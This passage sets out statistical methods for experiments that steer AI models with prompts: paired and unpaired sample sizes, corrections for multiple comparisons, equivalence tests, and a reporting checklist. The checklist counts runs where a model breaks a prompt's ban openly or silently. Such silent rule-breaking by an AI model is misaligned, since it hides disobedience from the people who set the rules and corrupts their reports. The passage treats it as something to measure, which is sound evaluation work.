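n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (p₁ − p₂)²

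σ² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and the correlation ρ measures how strongly the model tends to succeed and fail on the same problems in both conditions. If the tester uses different problems in each condition, ρ is zero, σ² is 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175, and n is about 140 problems per condition. The table shows how a correlation reduces n.

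| Correlation between outcomes | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 138 |
| 0.3 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 77 |

It usually helps to use the same problems in every condition. Some problems are hard whatever the prompt, and pairing the results by problem removes that variation. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

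Only pairs in which the model solves the problem in one condition but not the other help to show a difference between the conditions. The smallest detectable effect therefore depends on how often the two conditions disagree, as well as on the number of problems, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. With 77 mazes and a correlation of 0.5, we would expect only about eight disagreements. The formula is only approximate with so few, so a tester should round the number of mazes up generously. By the same formula, an unpaired test with 20 mazes per condition would detect a true fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% less than one time in five.

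Kotawala also warns about taking the number of problems that some common calculators give for an unpaired test and multiplying it by (1 − ρ) to allow for pairing. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala compared, this shortcut gives about half the correct number. For example, to distinguish accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 problems when the test needs 1,028.

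Comparing each of the other five conditions with the neutral prompt requires more problems, because one of the five may look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by five, which raises the unpaired requirement from 138 problems to about 205. Running 20 mazes seven times each measures how consistent the model is on those 20 but reveals little about other mazes, so it isn't equivalent to running 140 different mazes.

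Showing that a ban leaves accuracy unchanged takes far more problems. A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean the test was too small. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used one, with a margin of 2 percentage points, to compare prompts on a law school admission test. If a model is 90% accurate with either prompt, an unpaired test with that margin would need nearly 3,900 problems per condition to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

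### What to report

Testers should settle the main choices before they see any results, since they could otherwise pick whichever wording or label gives the most striking one. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) did this for an experiment on code repair that compared true error messages with false ones in the same layout. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends stating in advance the smallest effect a test can detect. A report on prompt steering should include:

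- **The plan:** the main comparison, the smallest change of interest, and the number of problems, with the date on which the tester fixed them.
- **The prompts:** the full text and length of every version, including wordings that didn't work.
- **The model:** its exact version, the dates of the runs, the reasoning effort, the token limit, and how many replies reached that limit.
- **The working:** whether the tester had the full trace, a summary or only the reply.
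- **The labels:** the rubric, whether the labellers knew which prompt produced each reply, and how well they agreed in each condition.
- **The outcomes:** for every condition, how many runs obeyed and succeeded, obeyed and failed, broke the ban openly, or broke it silently, with right and wrong answers counted separately for the violations.
- **The pairs:** how many problems the model solved with both prompts, with only one of them, and with neither.
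- **The effects:** the changes in strategy use and accuracy with margins of error, and their ratio only if strategy use clearly changed.
- **The positive control:** the same figures for the task on which the model could switch.
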